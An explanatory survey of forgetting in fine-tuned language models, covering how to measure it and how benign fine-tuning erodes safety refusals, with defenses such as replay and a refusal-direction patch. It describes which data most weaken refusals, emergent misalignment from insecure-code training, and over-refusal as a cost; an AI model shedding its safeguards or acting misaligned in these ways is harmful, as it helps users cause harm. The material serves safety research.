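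Kalajdzievski fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 6,400 general instructions. Accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the model changed its answer to 32.8% of them. Some of those answers changed from one wrong option to another. The figures imply that between 2.1% and 17.5% of all the questions went from right to wrong.

Another measure needs no old task at all. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities that the old and new models give to each possible answer y, using prompts from the new task:

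KL = Σ p_old(y) · log(p_old(y) / p_new(y))

This measure is zero if the two models give identical probabilities. It doesn't test any ability the model had before fine-tuning, so it is useful only if it predicts forgetting, and researchers disagree about how well it does.

The most familiar measure compares benchmark scores before and after fine-tuning. Unlike an image classifier's score, a language model's score depends on how the tester words the prompt. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, found that a model with extra training on code might answer a question about a US president and then continue with program code, which made the answer hard to extract. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem. Changing the prompt can therefore recover some lost behaviour without retraining, so a fair test should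 use more than one prompt.

### Lost answers behind an unchanged average

Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-choice questions before and after fine-tuning:

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 610 | 90 |
| Wrong before | 90 | 210 |

Accuracy is 70% both times, but the model now misses 90 questions it used to get right and gets 90 right that it used to miss. Harmon and colleagues divide the 90 newly missed questions by the total of 1,000, which gives 9%. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) divides them by the 700 questions the model originally got right, which gives 12.9%.

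Some of the lost answers were only lucky guesses. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random. With four choices, three-quarters of guesses are wrong, so 300 wrong answers imply 400 guesses, 100 of them lucky, and 600 answers that the model knew. They estimate the losses due to chance as

lucky share before × error rate after = 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03

The correction subtracts 30 questions, which leaves 60 real losses, but it is probably too small. If fine-tuning changed nothing and the model guessed again on the same 400 questions, about 75 of the 100 answers it had guessed correctly would turn wrong. Harmon and colleagues generated answers with some randomness, so even an unchanged model would lose some correct answers. Running the original model twice would show how many.

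Tests of almost 30 pairs of models, mostly from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, on 12 benchmarks showed mostly low to moderate forgetting, with larger losses in cultural knowledge. Larger models tended to forget less. The forgetting was milder than most fine-tuning experiments suggest, perhaps because developers tune and test a model before they release it.

Newer models also lose some correct answers while gaining others, a change that average scores can hide. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) reports further training of small models, including Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2, on recent text. Afterward, the models got 9% to 16% of the true-or-false questions they had originally answered correctly wrong, while most average scores stayed level or rose. Guesses on such questions are right half the time, so some of these losses are probably noise. But losses and gains both grew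 with the learning rate, and the net gain was largest at intermediate rates.

Other losses show up clearly in the average score. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning of a Qwen3 model on medical questions lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 32.5 points. Selecting the training examples by the size of their gradients reduced the drop to 2.5 points.

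### LoRA against full fine-tuning

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama-2-7B on code or mathematics, using either billions of tokens of raw text or question-and-answer pairs, and measured retention as the average score on three tests of common sense and science. After 20 billion tokens of Python code, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of programming problems and scored 54.5% on the retention tests, while the model trained with LoRA at rank 256 solved 22.4% and scored 61.7%.

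The title describes that experiment better than the others. When trained on question-and-answer pairs about code, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on programming while forgetting less. In mathematics, full fine-tuning gave the better tradeoff between learning and forgetting.

For each method, Biderman and colleagues used the learning rate that gave the best result on the new task. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* reports a similar mathematics experiment on the same model, but with a range of learning rates. In that experiment, full fine-tuning with AdamW, the optimiser used in pretraining, gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than LoRA. In a small GPT-2 model, for every LoRA checkpoint there was a full fine-tuning checkpoint that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. When the researchers kept only the learning rate that was best for the new task, they reproduced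 Biderman's result. The choice of learning rate can therefore reverse the ranking of the two methods, as in the vision experiments.

Using the same learning rate for LoRA and full fine-tuning also makes the comparison unfair. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested Qwen3 and Llama models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights on datasets from four companies. The best rate for LoRA was about 0.001 at every size, roughly 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. At its best rate, LoRA achieved a median 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement in loss. In one test in *Forgetting in Language Models*, LoRA learned less and forgot more, but every method used a rate of 0.00001, a hundredth of the best rate O'Neill et al. found for LoRA. Quercia's single low rate may also have put LoRA at a disadvantage in the vision experiments.

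A learning rate that is too high also increases forgetting. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning when both had learned the new task equally well, but it forgot more at large learning rates. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compares LoRA with five other methods that train few weights, on Qwen and Llama models. LoRA forgot least in nine of twelve settings. In one of the other three, it forgot most, after the selection procedure had picked an unusually high learning rate for it.

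Low forgetting can also mean that a model learned little. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, an older text model, on several tasks in turn. Forgetting was 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and only 0.6 with LoRA, but full fine-tuning still gave the higher final average accuracy, at 64.5% against 59.5%.

LoRA does not guarantee retention in practice. The developers of Racka-4B, a Hungarian version of Qwen3-4B, chose LoRA partly to limit forgetting. *Made in Hungary* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B scored higher than Racka-4B on every benchmark examined, with the largest gap in programming.

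### Learning more without forgetting more

In LoRA runs at ranks from 8 to 256, Kalajdzievski found that forgetting rose in a nearly straight line as the loss on the new task fell, whatever the rank. The line accounted for 95% of the variation on one dataset and 97% on the other. If this held in general, neither early stopping nor training fewer weights would let a model learn the same amount and forget less.

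Those runs varied the rank and the number of steps. When later work changed other parts of the training, the pattern no longer held. Rofin and colleagues found that models trained with lower learning rates forgot less at the same fine-tuning loss. *Forgetting in Language Models* goes further by having the model generate examples of its own old data, which an image classifier can't do.

Researchers gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that opens a text, and it generated passages that resembled pretraining data, such as research articles, stories and code. They then fine-tuned it on Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, with a penalty for changing its predictions on those passages. The model learned Verilog and kept almost all of its accuracy on three benchmarks of science and general knowledge. Learning without Forgetting uses a similar penalty for image models, but applies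 it only to images from the new task.

Another form of the penalty, which trained the model to predict text from a different model's pretraining data, led to more forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers suggest this happened because the model had to learn this unfamiliar text as well as Verilog.

Replay of this kind is limited by the model's capacity. One small model pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight couldn't get better at Spanish without getting worse at English, but a model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight could. At equal pretraining loss, larger models forgot less. This may help reconcile Ramasesh's finding that larger models forget less with Hwang's finding of larger losses after more pretraining.

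### Base models that forget less

Pretraining settings also affect forgetting. Watts and colleagues pretrained small language models (20 to 150 million weights) in more than 80 runs, then fine-tuned them about 3,500 times. They compared the base models by their full learning-forgetting frontiers.

Their main method was sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights w where the loss stays low even after a small change ε:

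minimise over w: the highest value of loss(w + ε), for any ε no longer than ρ

Each training step first moves the weights a short way to where the loss is higher, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This steers training towards gently curved regions, where the quadratic account predicts less forgetting.

Watts and colleagues compared models with 60 million weights that had been pretrained on 192 billion tokens and had then learned a code dataset equally well. Loss on general text rose by 0.5 in the model pretrained with AdamW and by 0.1 in the one pretrained with SAM. SAM's advantage grew with the amount of pretraining. A higher peak learning rate in pretraining also improved the tradeoff between learning new data and retaining general performance, even when it made the base model slightly worse.

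SAM roughly doubles the computation per step, so the researchers also tested using it only in a late phase of pretraining. They trained OLMo-2-1B, an open model with a billion weights, on a further 50 billion tokens. The SAM version started with a slightly lower benchmark average (42.9 against 43.2), but it forgot 31% less after fine-tuning on one mathematics dataset, 22% less on another and 35% less on general instructions. The paper's results section reports a benefit on a fourth dataset, on music, but its conclusion reports none.

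These experiments suggest that the base model with better scores before fine-tuning can be the worse starting point, although people usually choose a base model by those scores. Nobody has yet tested this recipe on a large model.

### Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce answers from another source, while reinforcement learning has the model write its own answers and makes the successful ones more likely. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used each method to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They tried dozens of training settings and tested the model's earlier abilities on six benchmarks. As the new skill improved, scores on these benchmarks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most steeply after training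 on mathematics.

They explain that a task often has many good answers. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 60% of the time and by method B 20% of the time, and fails the other 20%. Keeping only its own correct answers gives 75% A and 25% B, which preserves its old preference. A supervised dataset in which every solution uses B would lead to the same score but move the model much further from where it started.

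Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones, then measured how much it forgot of an earlier task, classifying pictures of clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit, so the network could label the images in many equally correct ways. KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned networks on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while changes in weights or features accounted for at most 58%. Supervised training on the correct labels closest to the network's original behaviour caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

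In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. On the chemistry task, training only on the model's own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, worked about as well as the full reinforcement method. The benefit therefore seems to come from using the model's own answers.

Later studies find the link less reliable. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families forgot more at higher divergence on one dataset but often forgot less on another. Each correlation was calculated from only six results. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning preserved more of a Qwen2.5 model's internal circuits but taught the new task more slowly. Some of its apparent advantage could therefore disappear if methods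 were compared after the model had learned the new task equally well.

The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning also causes substantial forgetting comes from *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that takes images as well as text, on five recent reasoning tasks, one after another. Its average score on eleven other benchmarks fell from 59.5% to 44.9% with supervised fine-tuning, and to between 50.9% and 53.1% with three reinforcement learning methods. The loss of 6 to 9 points with reinforcement learning was smaller, but still substantial.

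Luo and colleagues argue that divergence on the new task can be used to measure forgetting only when the old and new tasks are similar. A model can retain its earlier behaviour on chart questions but lose it on geometry questions. Penalising divergence on the current task made their models learn less and did not consistently improve their final accuracy. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why reinforcement learning can preserve old behaviour, but it assumes a training target that explicitly includes that behaviour. Divergence is worth monitoring because it takes little compute to measure, but it can't replace tests of the old abilities.

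### Spurious forgetting

Language models can also answer questions incorrectly when they still store the answers. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, taught a model the birthdays, universities and employers of 100,000 invented people and trained it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

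To find out what remained, they retrained copies of the model for one pass through half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for the model at step 150 and to 96% for the model at the end of training. This is stronger evidence of retained knowledge than a successful linear probe, because a model can't work out an invented person's birthday from other people's birthdays.

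The repair needed a lot of old data, so Zheng and colleagues also looked for a way to prevent the loss. Freezing the lower layers during the new training raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%. The other methods that used no stored data reached at most 22%.

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* reports that a small transformer recovered some forgotten facts without further training on old examples. The researchers first taught it facts about two groups of invented people, with each group's answers drawn from a separate list. They then trained it on new people whose answers all came from the second list. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and later declined slowly.

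The collapse happens because the model first learns that answers now come from the second list. This shifts its representations of all the facts in a common direction, which favors the new answers but keeps the old facts distinct. The model also rescales each representation to a fixed size, so a large common shift shrinks the details that identify each person. Once the model needs those details to get the new answers right, training reduces the shift and the model can recall the old facts again. The slow decline comes instead from small changes that accumulate in the representations of individual facts.

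Subtracting the common change from the logits removed the collapse entirely, much as adding a constant restored accuracy on the absent classes in Mai's image models. A higher learning rate deepened the collapse, so some of the extra forgetting at high rates may be temporary.

The same thing happened in OLMo 2 1B when the researchers taught it arbitrary facts about invented people. When they taught it the manufacturers of real products, the old facts never came back by themselves. The kind of product helps predict the kind of manufacturer, so the common shift stayed useful. Removing the strongest direction from each weight matrix's update still restored most of the old facts, but made the model somewhat worse at recalling the new ones. This evidence comes from one pretrained model, and the two sets of new facts differed in other ways too. But it shows that a model can keep failing a test throughout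 training while most of the knowledge is still in its weights.

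## Loss of safety behaviour in fine-tuned language models

Safety behaviour, such as refusing to help with fraud or malware, is unusually vulnerable to forgetting. Chat models learn it late in training, from far less data than pretraining uses. A company's own fine-tuning data contain few if any harmful requests, so the training error and the score on similar test data will not show whether the model has stopped refusing them.

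General benchmarks can miss a loss of safety behaviour too. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless data made Kimi-Audio, a language model that takes spoken input, comply with harmful requests 53 percentage points more often in one test, while its accuracy on reasoning problems fell by only 5.3 points.

### The first results with harmless data

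Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that users could cause this loss by accident. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat for one epoch on Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of everyday instructions with answers. They also connected the Llama model to an image encoder and trained it on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of conversations about images.

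They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 from each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies forbid. GPT-4 rated the responses from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The table gives the share of responses rated 5.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
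| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates vary because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the categories where the models lost the most safety behaviour. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the loss worse, but extra epochs didn't always do so.

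Qi and colleagues suggested that the models may have forgotten their safety training, or that training them to be more helpful may have made them less cautious.

### Newer models

Later open models have the same weakness, and how much safety behaviour they lose depends heavily on which harmless examples they are trained on. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ranked Dolly's examples by how much they expected each one to weaken safety. For each of five risk levels, they then fine-tuned separate copies of three models on 1,000 examples. The table shows the share of harmful questions that received an unsafe answer.

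| Model | Highest risk | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 79.8% | 57.3% | 37.5% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 45.3% | 14.7% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 0.4% |

Rankings calculated with a Qwen model also predicted the damage to a Llama model, and vice versa, so some of the risk comes from the examples themselves.

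Chance also affects measured safety. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and Dolly five times each, changing only the random seed. They tested every version on 440 harmful requests. After four epochs on Dolly, one version of Llama complied with 73% of them and another with 82%. Results also varied when they repeated the test on a single model, because the models choose words with some randomness. A difference of a few points between two fine-tuned models may therefore be due to chance.

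### Treating safety training as the first task

*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats the loss of safety behaviour as a case of catastrophic forgetting. It takes safety training as the first task and the user's data as the second, then applies remedies from continual learning. It considers a fine-tuning service where users upload data and the provider controls the training and holds the safety examples.

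For the first task, they trained LLaMA2-7B, a pretrained model without Meta's safety training, on 10,000 examples. Half were harmful requests paired with refusals. The rest were harmless requests that look harmful, included so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse anything that sounds dangerous. For the second task, they used 5,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, 5,000 film-review sentences from SST2 to label as positive or negative, or 10,000 Python exercises. They trained for three epochs using LoRA at rank 8.

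Their safety measure is the share of harmful requests that the model answers, as judged by another language model and averaged over three test sets. The table gives this share for harmless user data, with the score on the user's task in brackets.

| Method | Mathematics | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% (24.8%) | 6.2% (95.4%) | 46.4% (20.7%) |
| Dark experience replay (DER) | 0.5% (22.0%) | 0.7% (94.4%) | 0.5% (18.9%) |
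| Refresh Learning | 0.2% (22.0%) | 0.2% (87.3%) | 0.0% (20.1%) |
| A-GEM | 0.9% (22.6%) | 1.6% (95.4%) | 0.4% (20.7%) |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8% (23.8%) | 1.6% (92.2%) | 8.7% (8.5%) |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7% (20.4%) | 2.1% (94.5%) | 4.3% (18.9%) |
| MagMax | 16.0% (22.8%) | 2.2% (90.4%) | 9.3% (14.6%) |

After ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics, a model answered two-thirds of the harmful requests, while fine-tuning on film reviews did little damage. This may be because the review task teaches the model to give one-word labels, which have little in common with a full answer to a request.

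The three methods that reuse stored safety examples worked best. DER and Refresh Learning both replay the examples during training, and Refresh Learning also makes the model unlearn a little before each step. A-GEM uses them to check each update. It compares the gradient for the user's data, g, with the gradient for the stored examples, s. If the two conflict (g · s is negative), it removes the conflicting part:

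new g = g − (g · s / s · s) · s

For example, if g = (3, −1) and s = (0, 1), the new gradient is (3, 0). The update still changes the first weight but leaves the second unchanged, which avoids the harm to safety.

The other methods store no examples. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that matter most for safety, hardly helped on mathematics and cut the coding score by more than half. MagMax merges the two trained models by keeping the larger change to each weight. Learning without Forgetting did much better than either, keeping the share of harmful requests that the model answered below 5% without any safety examples. This version keeps the model's last-layer features close to their old values on the user's own data, much like the feature penalty that Mukhoti and colleagues used on CLIP.

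### How dark experience replay works

DER stores a small set of harmful requests and their refusals, together with the logits that the model gave before the user's data changed it. Training then minimises

loss = loss on the user's data + λ · average of ‖current logits − stored logits‖²

where the average is over the stored examples. Suppose that at the start of a reply to a harmful request, the safe model gave the words "I", "Sure" and "Here" logits of 6, 2 and 1. After some training on mathematics they are 4, 5 and 1, so the model now prefers "Sure". The penalty is 2² + 3² + 0² = 13, and reducing it moves the logits back towards a refusal. An ordinary refusal example only tells the model that "I" is the right word. The stored logits also record how strongly the safe model preferred it, and the penalty disappears once the old values return.

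The number of stored examples was 5% of the number of user examples, or 250 for mathematics. When all the user's data was harmless, A-GEM preserved safety about as well as DER and lost slightly less accuracy. Alssum and colleagues prefer DER because it preserved safety much better than A-GEM when some of the user's data was deliberately harmful. In those runs, cutting the stored examples from 250 to 50 raised the share of harmful requests answered only from 2.3% to 3.5%.

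DER also reduced harmful answers in two other models fine-tuned on GSM8K, though the paper doesn't specify whether this data was entirely harmless. Mistral-7B answered 7.1% of the harmful requests with DER and 83.7% with ordinary fine-tuning. For Gemma-2B, the figures were 4.0% and 78.8%. Mathematics scores stayed within about two points.

For harmless user data, Alssum and colleagues did not test the simplest form of replay, which mixes refusals into that data as ordinary training examples. Their results therefore don't show how much the stored logits add. Qi and colleagues tried plain mixing, but it only lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning on Alpaca from 31.8% to about 20%, and 1,000 safety examples helped no more than 250. The two studies are hard to compare because their models, data and tests all differ.

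Another difference is that Alssum's model learned to refuse from 10,000 examples, while commercial developers use much more elaborate safety training. Simpler safety training may be easier to lose, so the 66% figure may not be typical of released chat models.

### Is the loss really forgetting?

The success of replay is consistent with forgetting but doesn't prove it, because training on refusals would make a model refuse more often regardless of why it had stopped refusing.

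In a more direct test, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions in Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with ones written by Llama-3.2-1B, then fine-tuned that model on them. The resulting model was much less harmful than the same model trained on the original answers. The fine-tuning procedure was the same in both cases, so the damage came mainly from the content or style of the datasets' original answers. Shenfeld and colleagues found that models also retained other abilities better when they learned from their own answers.

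Fraser and colleagues describe their models as instruction-tuned, but their links lead to the pretrained versions. If they used those, the models would have had little safety training to forget, and the original answers may have taught them to follow instructions in general, including harmful ones.

Qi's second explanation, a conflict between helpfulness and caution, also has a parallel in the vision experiments. Fine-tuning kept lowering the logits of classes absent from the training data, so Mai's image models predicted those classes less often. It similarly discourages refusal when every training example rewards a direct answer. The model might then learn to always answer, which would hide its earlier refusal behaviour without erasing it.

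### Proposed causes

Wang and colleagues review several explanations of why safety behaviour is so fragile. They differ in what they predict.

One possible explanation for the loss of safety behaviour is that safety training mostly changes the first few words of a reply. Once a model has begun its reply to a harmful request with "Sure, here is", it tends to go on and comply. If this explanation is right, fine-tuning on data full of direct answers would weaken safety behaviour by changing how replies begin, and protecting only those first words should prevent most of the loss.

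Another possibility is that refusal depends on a small share of the weights, in which case protecting those weights should be enough to preserve it. Elastic weight consolidation is designed to do this, and its poor result on mathematics is evidence against the simplest version of the idea. However, the method may have protected the wrong weights.

A third explanation, which Ji and colleagues call elasticity, is that fine-tuning pulls a model back towards its pretraining, because pretraining used far more data than safety training. Elasticity alone doesn't explain why Qwen3-8B answers 71% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on one set of 1,000 harmless examples, but only 3% after fine-tuning on another.

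The last explanation concerns the fine-tuning data. Hsiung and colleagues found that safety declines more when these data resemble the data used for safety training. Fraser and colleagues summarise work by He and colleagues, which found that lists, bullet points and mathematical formats do the most harm. The large differences between Wang's risk levels also suggest that the data matter, but they don't show which property of the examples is responsible.

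Wang and colleagues also followed the weights during training. They made one version of each model safer and another less safe, and took the change in weights each time as a direction, V. At every step of harmless fine-tuning, they measured how far the weights had moved along each direction:

distance along V = (current weights − original weights) · V / ‖V‖

Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples moved its weights steadily in the unsafe direction and hardly at all along the safe one. Its safety score had fallen only from about 5 to 4 by the time the distance reached 6, but it then dropped below 1 even though the weights were moving more slowly. This suggests that a model's safety can withstand some change in the weights but falls quickly beyond a certain point. Llama-2-7B-Chat behaved similarly, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's safety declined more evenly when it was trained on Alpaca.

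The choice of training methods weakens this evidence of a drift specifically towards unsafe behaviour. The researchers made the unsafe version with supervised fine-tuning, which they also used for the harmless data, but made the safe version with a different method. Any two rounds of supervised fine-tuning may move the weights in partly the same direction. Comparing the movement with a direction from unrelated, harmless supervised training would show how much of it is specific to safety.

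The explanations are compatible. The data could determine the direction in which fine-tuning moves a model's weights, while the distribution of safety behaviour across those weights determines how far they can move before refusals fail. So far the evidence is stronger for the role of the data, because changing only the examples changes the outcome so much.

### Is refusal lost or overridden?

If fine-tuning erases a model's ability to recognise harmful requests, restoring refusals requires new safety training. A small correction might be enough if the model still recognises these requests but no longer refuses them.

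Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, built such a correction from the original chat model alone. They gave it harmful and harmless prompts and took the difference between its average internal features for the two groups. Scaled to length one, this difference is a direction v. For selected weight matrices in the fine-tuned model, they then add

change in weights = λ · v(vᵀW)

where W is the original model's matrix. For any input, the patch calculates how strongly the original layer would have responded along v and adds a fraction λ of that to the output. If the original response was 5 and λ is 0.2, it adds 1. The patch requires no training, and one patch serves all the models derived from the same original.

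Across eight models related to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the average safety score had fallen by 4.9 points. The patch raised it by about 8.5 points, with little change in over-refusal or general ability. This is good evidence that the fine-tuned models still contained usable information about harmful requests, because the patch works on the features those models produce. The patch plays a role similar to that of the new classification head that restores an image model's accuracy.

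But the patch raised safety above its original level, and it also raised safety in a group of Qwen models whose average safety had not fallen. It seems to strengthen refusal in general, so the size of the gain doesn't measure how much hidden behaviour it recovered. Fine-tuning may have removed some refusals and overridden others that the model could still produce.

A cleaner test would follow the method Zheng and colleagues used to identify spurious forgetting. Researchers could retrain a fine-tuned model to refuse requests in a few categories, such as fraud, and test it on others, such as malware. They would need to compare it with a model given the same refusal training but no earlier safety training, because a model learning to refuse for the first time can also generalise from one category to another.

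### Newly learned bad conduct

A model that has lost its refusals gives harmful answers when asked for them. Betley and colleagues use the term emergent misalignment for a model behaving badly in areas unrelated to its fine-tuning. They trained a model to write insecure code and found that it gave misaligned responses to unrelated questions, as Fraser and colleagues recount.

Forgetting alone doesn't explain this, because the model is doing something new. Researchers can distinguish forgetting from newly learned behaviour by asking harmless questions, which a model that has only forgotten how to refuse should answer normally. They can also test the pretrained model from before safety training. If it doesn't show the bad behaviour either, fine-tuning probably taught it. The distinction affects the remedy, because replaying refusal examples in training may restore refusal without correcting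 the new behaviour.

A count of refusals also doesn't measure how bad the answers are. Fraser and colleagues scored responses to requests for hate speech with a tool that estimates how toxic readers would find them. Mistral-7B's answers were more toxic after fine-tuning on Dolly, both on average and at the extreme. Llama-3.2-1B complied more often after fine-tuning, but the average toxicity of its answers changed much less.

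### Why over-refusal matters

A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on harmful requests but is useless. Safety tests therefore also need harmless requests, especially ones with alarming words. XSTest, a common test, includes "How can I kill a Python process?", a routine question about stopping a computer program.

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied how many and what kind of safety examples to mix into harmless fine-tuning data. They first compared refusals of harmful requests, safe answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests and normal answers to harmless requests. Fifty refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most.

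They then trained LLaMA 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus a varying number of safety examples. The table compares examples picked at random with refusals spread evenly over different kinds of harm. Scores run from 0 (no harm) to 4 (severe harm).

| Safety examples added | Picked at random | Refusals, evenly spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
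| 500 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Careful selection helped most at around 150 examples and made little difference at 500 or more. The paper's abstract reports a 41% reduction in harm from 0.05% extra data, but the matching result in its tables used 100 examples, which is 0.5%. The paper calls the model LLaMA 2 7B, the name of the version without safety training. If the experiments used that version, the added examples taught the model to refuse rather than preserving safety behaviour it already had.

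Adding too many safety examples made the models reject harmless requests, so the mixture with the lowest harm score isn't necessarily the best. In the harsher runs by Alssum and colleagues, models trained with DER also refused between 8.9% and 16.1% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning. Models trained with Learning without Forgetting refused at most 3.0%. DER's stored examples were all harmful requests with refusals, so they didn't protect the model's answers to harmless requests. Storing some harmless requests with their answers as well might reduce these refusals.

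### Audits of published models

In most of these experiments, the researchers fine-tuned the models themselves. Han and Takahashi also tested models that other people had published on Hugging Face. The table shows the difference in points between nine of these models and the chat models they are based on. It leaves out a pretrained model and two whose makers had deliberately made them less safe. Negative numbers are worse, and in the third column they mean the model refused more harmless requests.

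| Published model | Safety | Answering harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Based on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct* | | | |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | −14.2 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | −5.7 | −1.7 | −12.0 |
| code-instruct | −3.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 |
| CyberXP_Agent | −2.0 | +10.3 | −9.9 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | −1.1 | −0.9 | −8.7 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | +6.2 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
| *Based on Qwen3-1.7B* | | | |
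| Sushi-Coder | −13.5 | −9.0 | −16.9 |
| DynaGuard-1.7B | +0.5 | −23.0 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | +18.5 | −29.7 | −0.6 |

Six of the nine fine-tuned models score lower on safety than their originals, but only two by more than 10 points. All nine lost some general ability. Qwen3-1.7B-FC scores much higher on safety than its original, but it also refuses far more harmless requests. Code-instruct scores slightly lower on safety than its original and refuses far fewer harmless requests.

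The sample favours well-documented models, and all nine are small. The safety score may also be a coarse measure, since one of the omitted Llama models scored only 1.9 points below the original despite being edited specifically to remove refusals.

Audits of medical models also give mixed results. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. Seven of the medical models broke safety rules less often, but the overall difference was not significant. The UltraMedical models did better than their counterparts, while Meditron3 and OpenBioLLM did worse. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical ethics in Japanese, medical fine-tuning lowered the safety scores of both the smaller Qwen3-8B (from 5.60 to 4.50) and the larger Qwen3-32B (from 6.40 to 4.85).

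These audits show that safety loss is common in published models but far from universal. Neither a model's purpose nor its size reliably predicts whether it has become less safe, so each model needs testing.

### Who must retest a modified model

In the European Union, the AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, a category that covers most large language models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when someone who modifies such a model becomes a provider. The main criterion is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained on two trillion tokens, full fine-tuning would have to use roughly 670 billion more tokens to meet this criterion. None of the fine-tuning experiments described here comes close to the one-third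 threshold.

If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines set a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for models that pose systemic risk, which include the most powerful models, and a third of 10²³ for others. A modifier who exceeds the threshold generally has duties only for the modification, such as documenting the changes and new data. Someone who modifies a systemic-risk model this much must also evaluate the result and assess its risks.

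The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning creates no provider duties. It also notes that the guidelines are not legally binding, although the Commission bases its enforcement on them. That enforcement has begun, and the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

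The threshold is based on the effort put into a modification, which is a poor guide to its effect on safety. Llama-2-7b-Chat became markedly less safe after one epoch of fine-tuning on Alpaca, yet these rules would not require the user who fine-tuned it to retest it.

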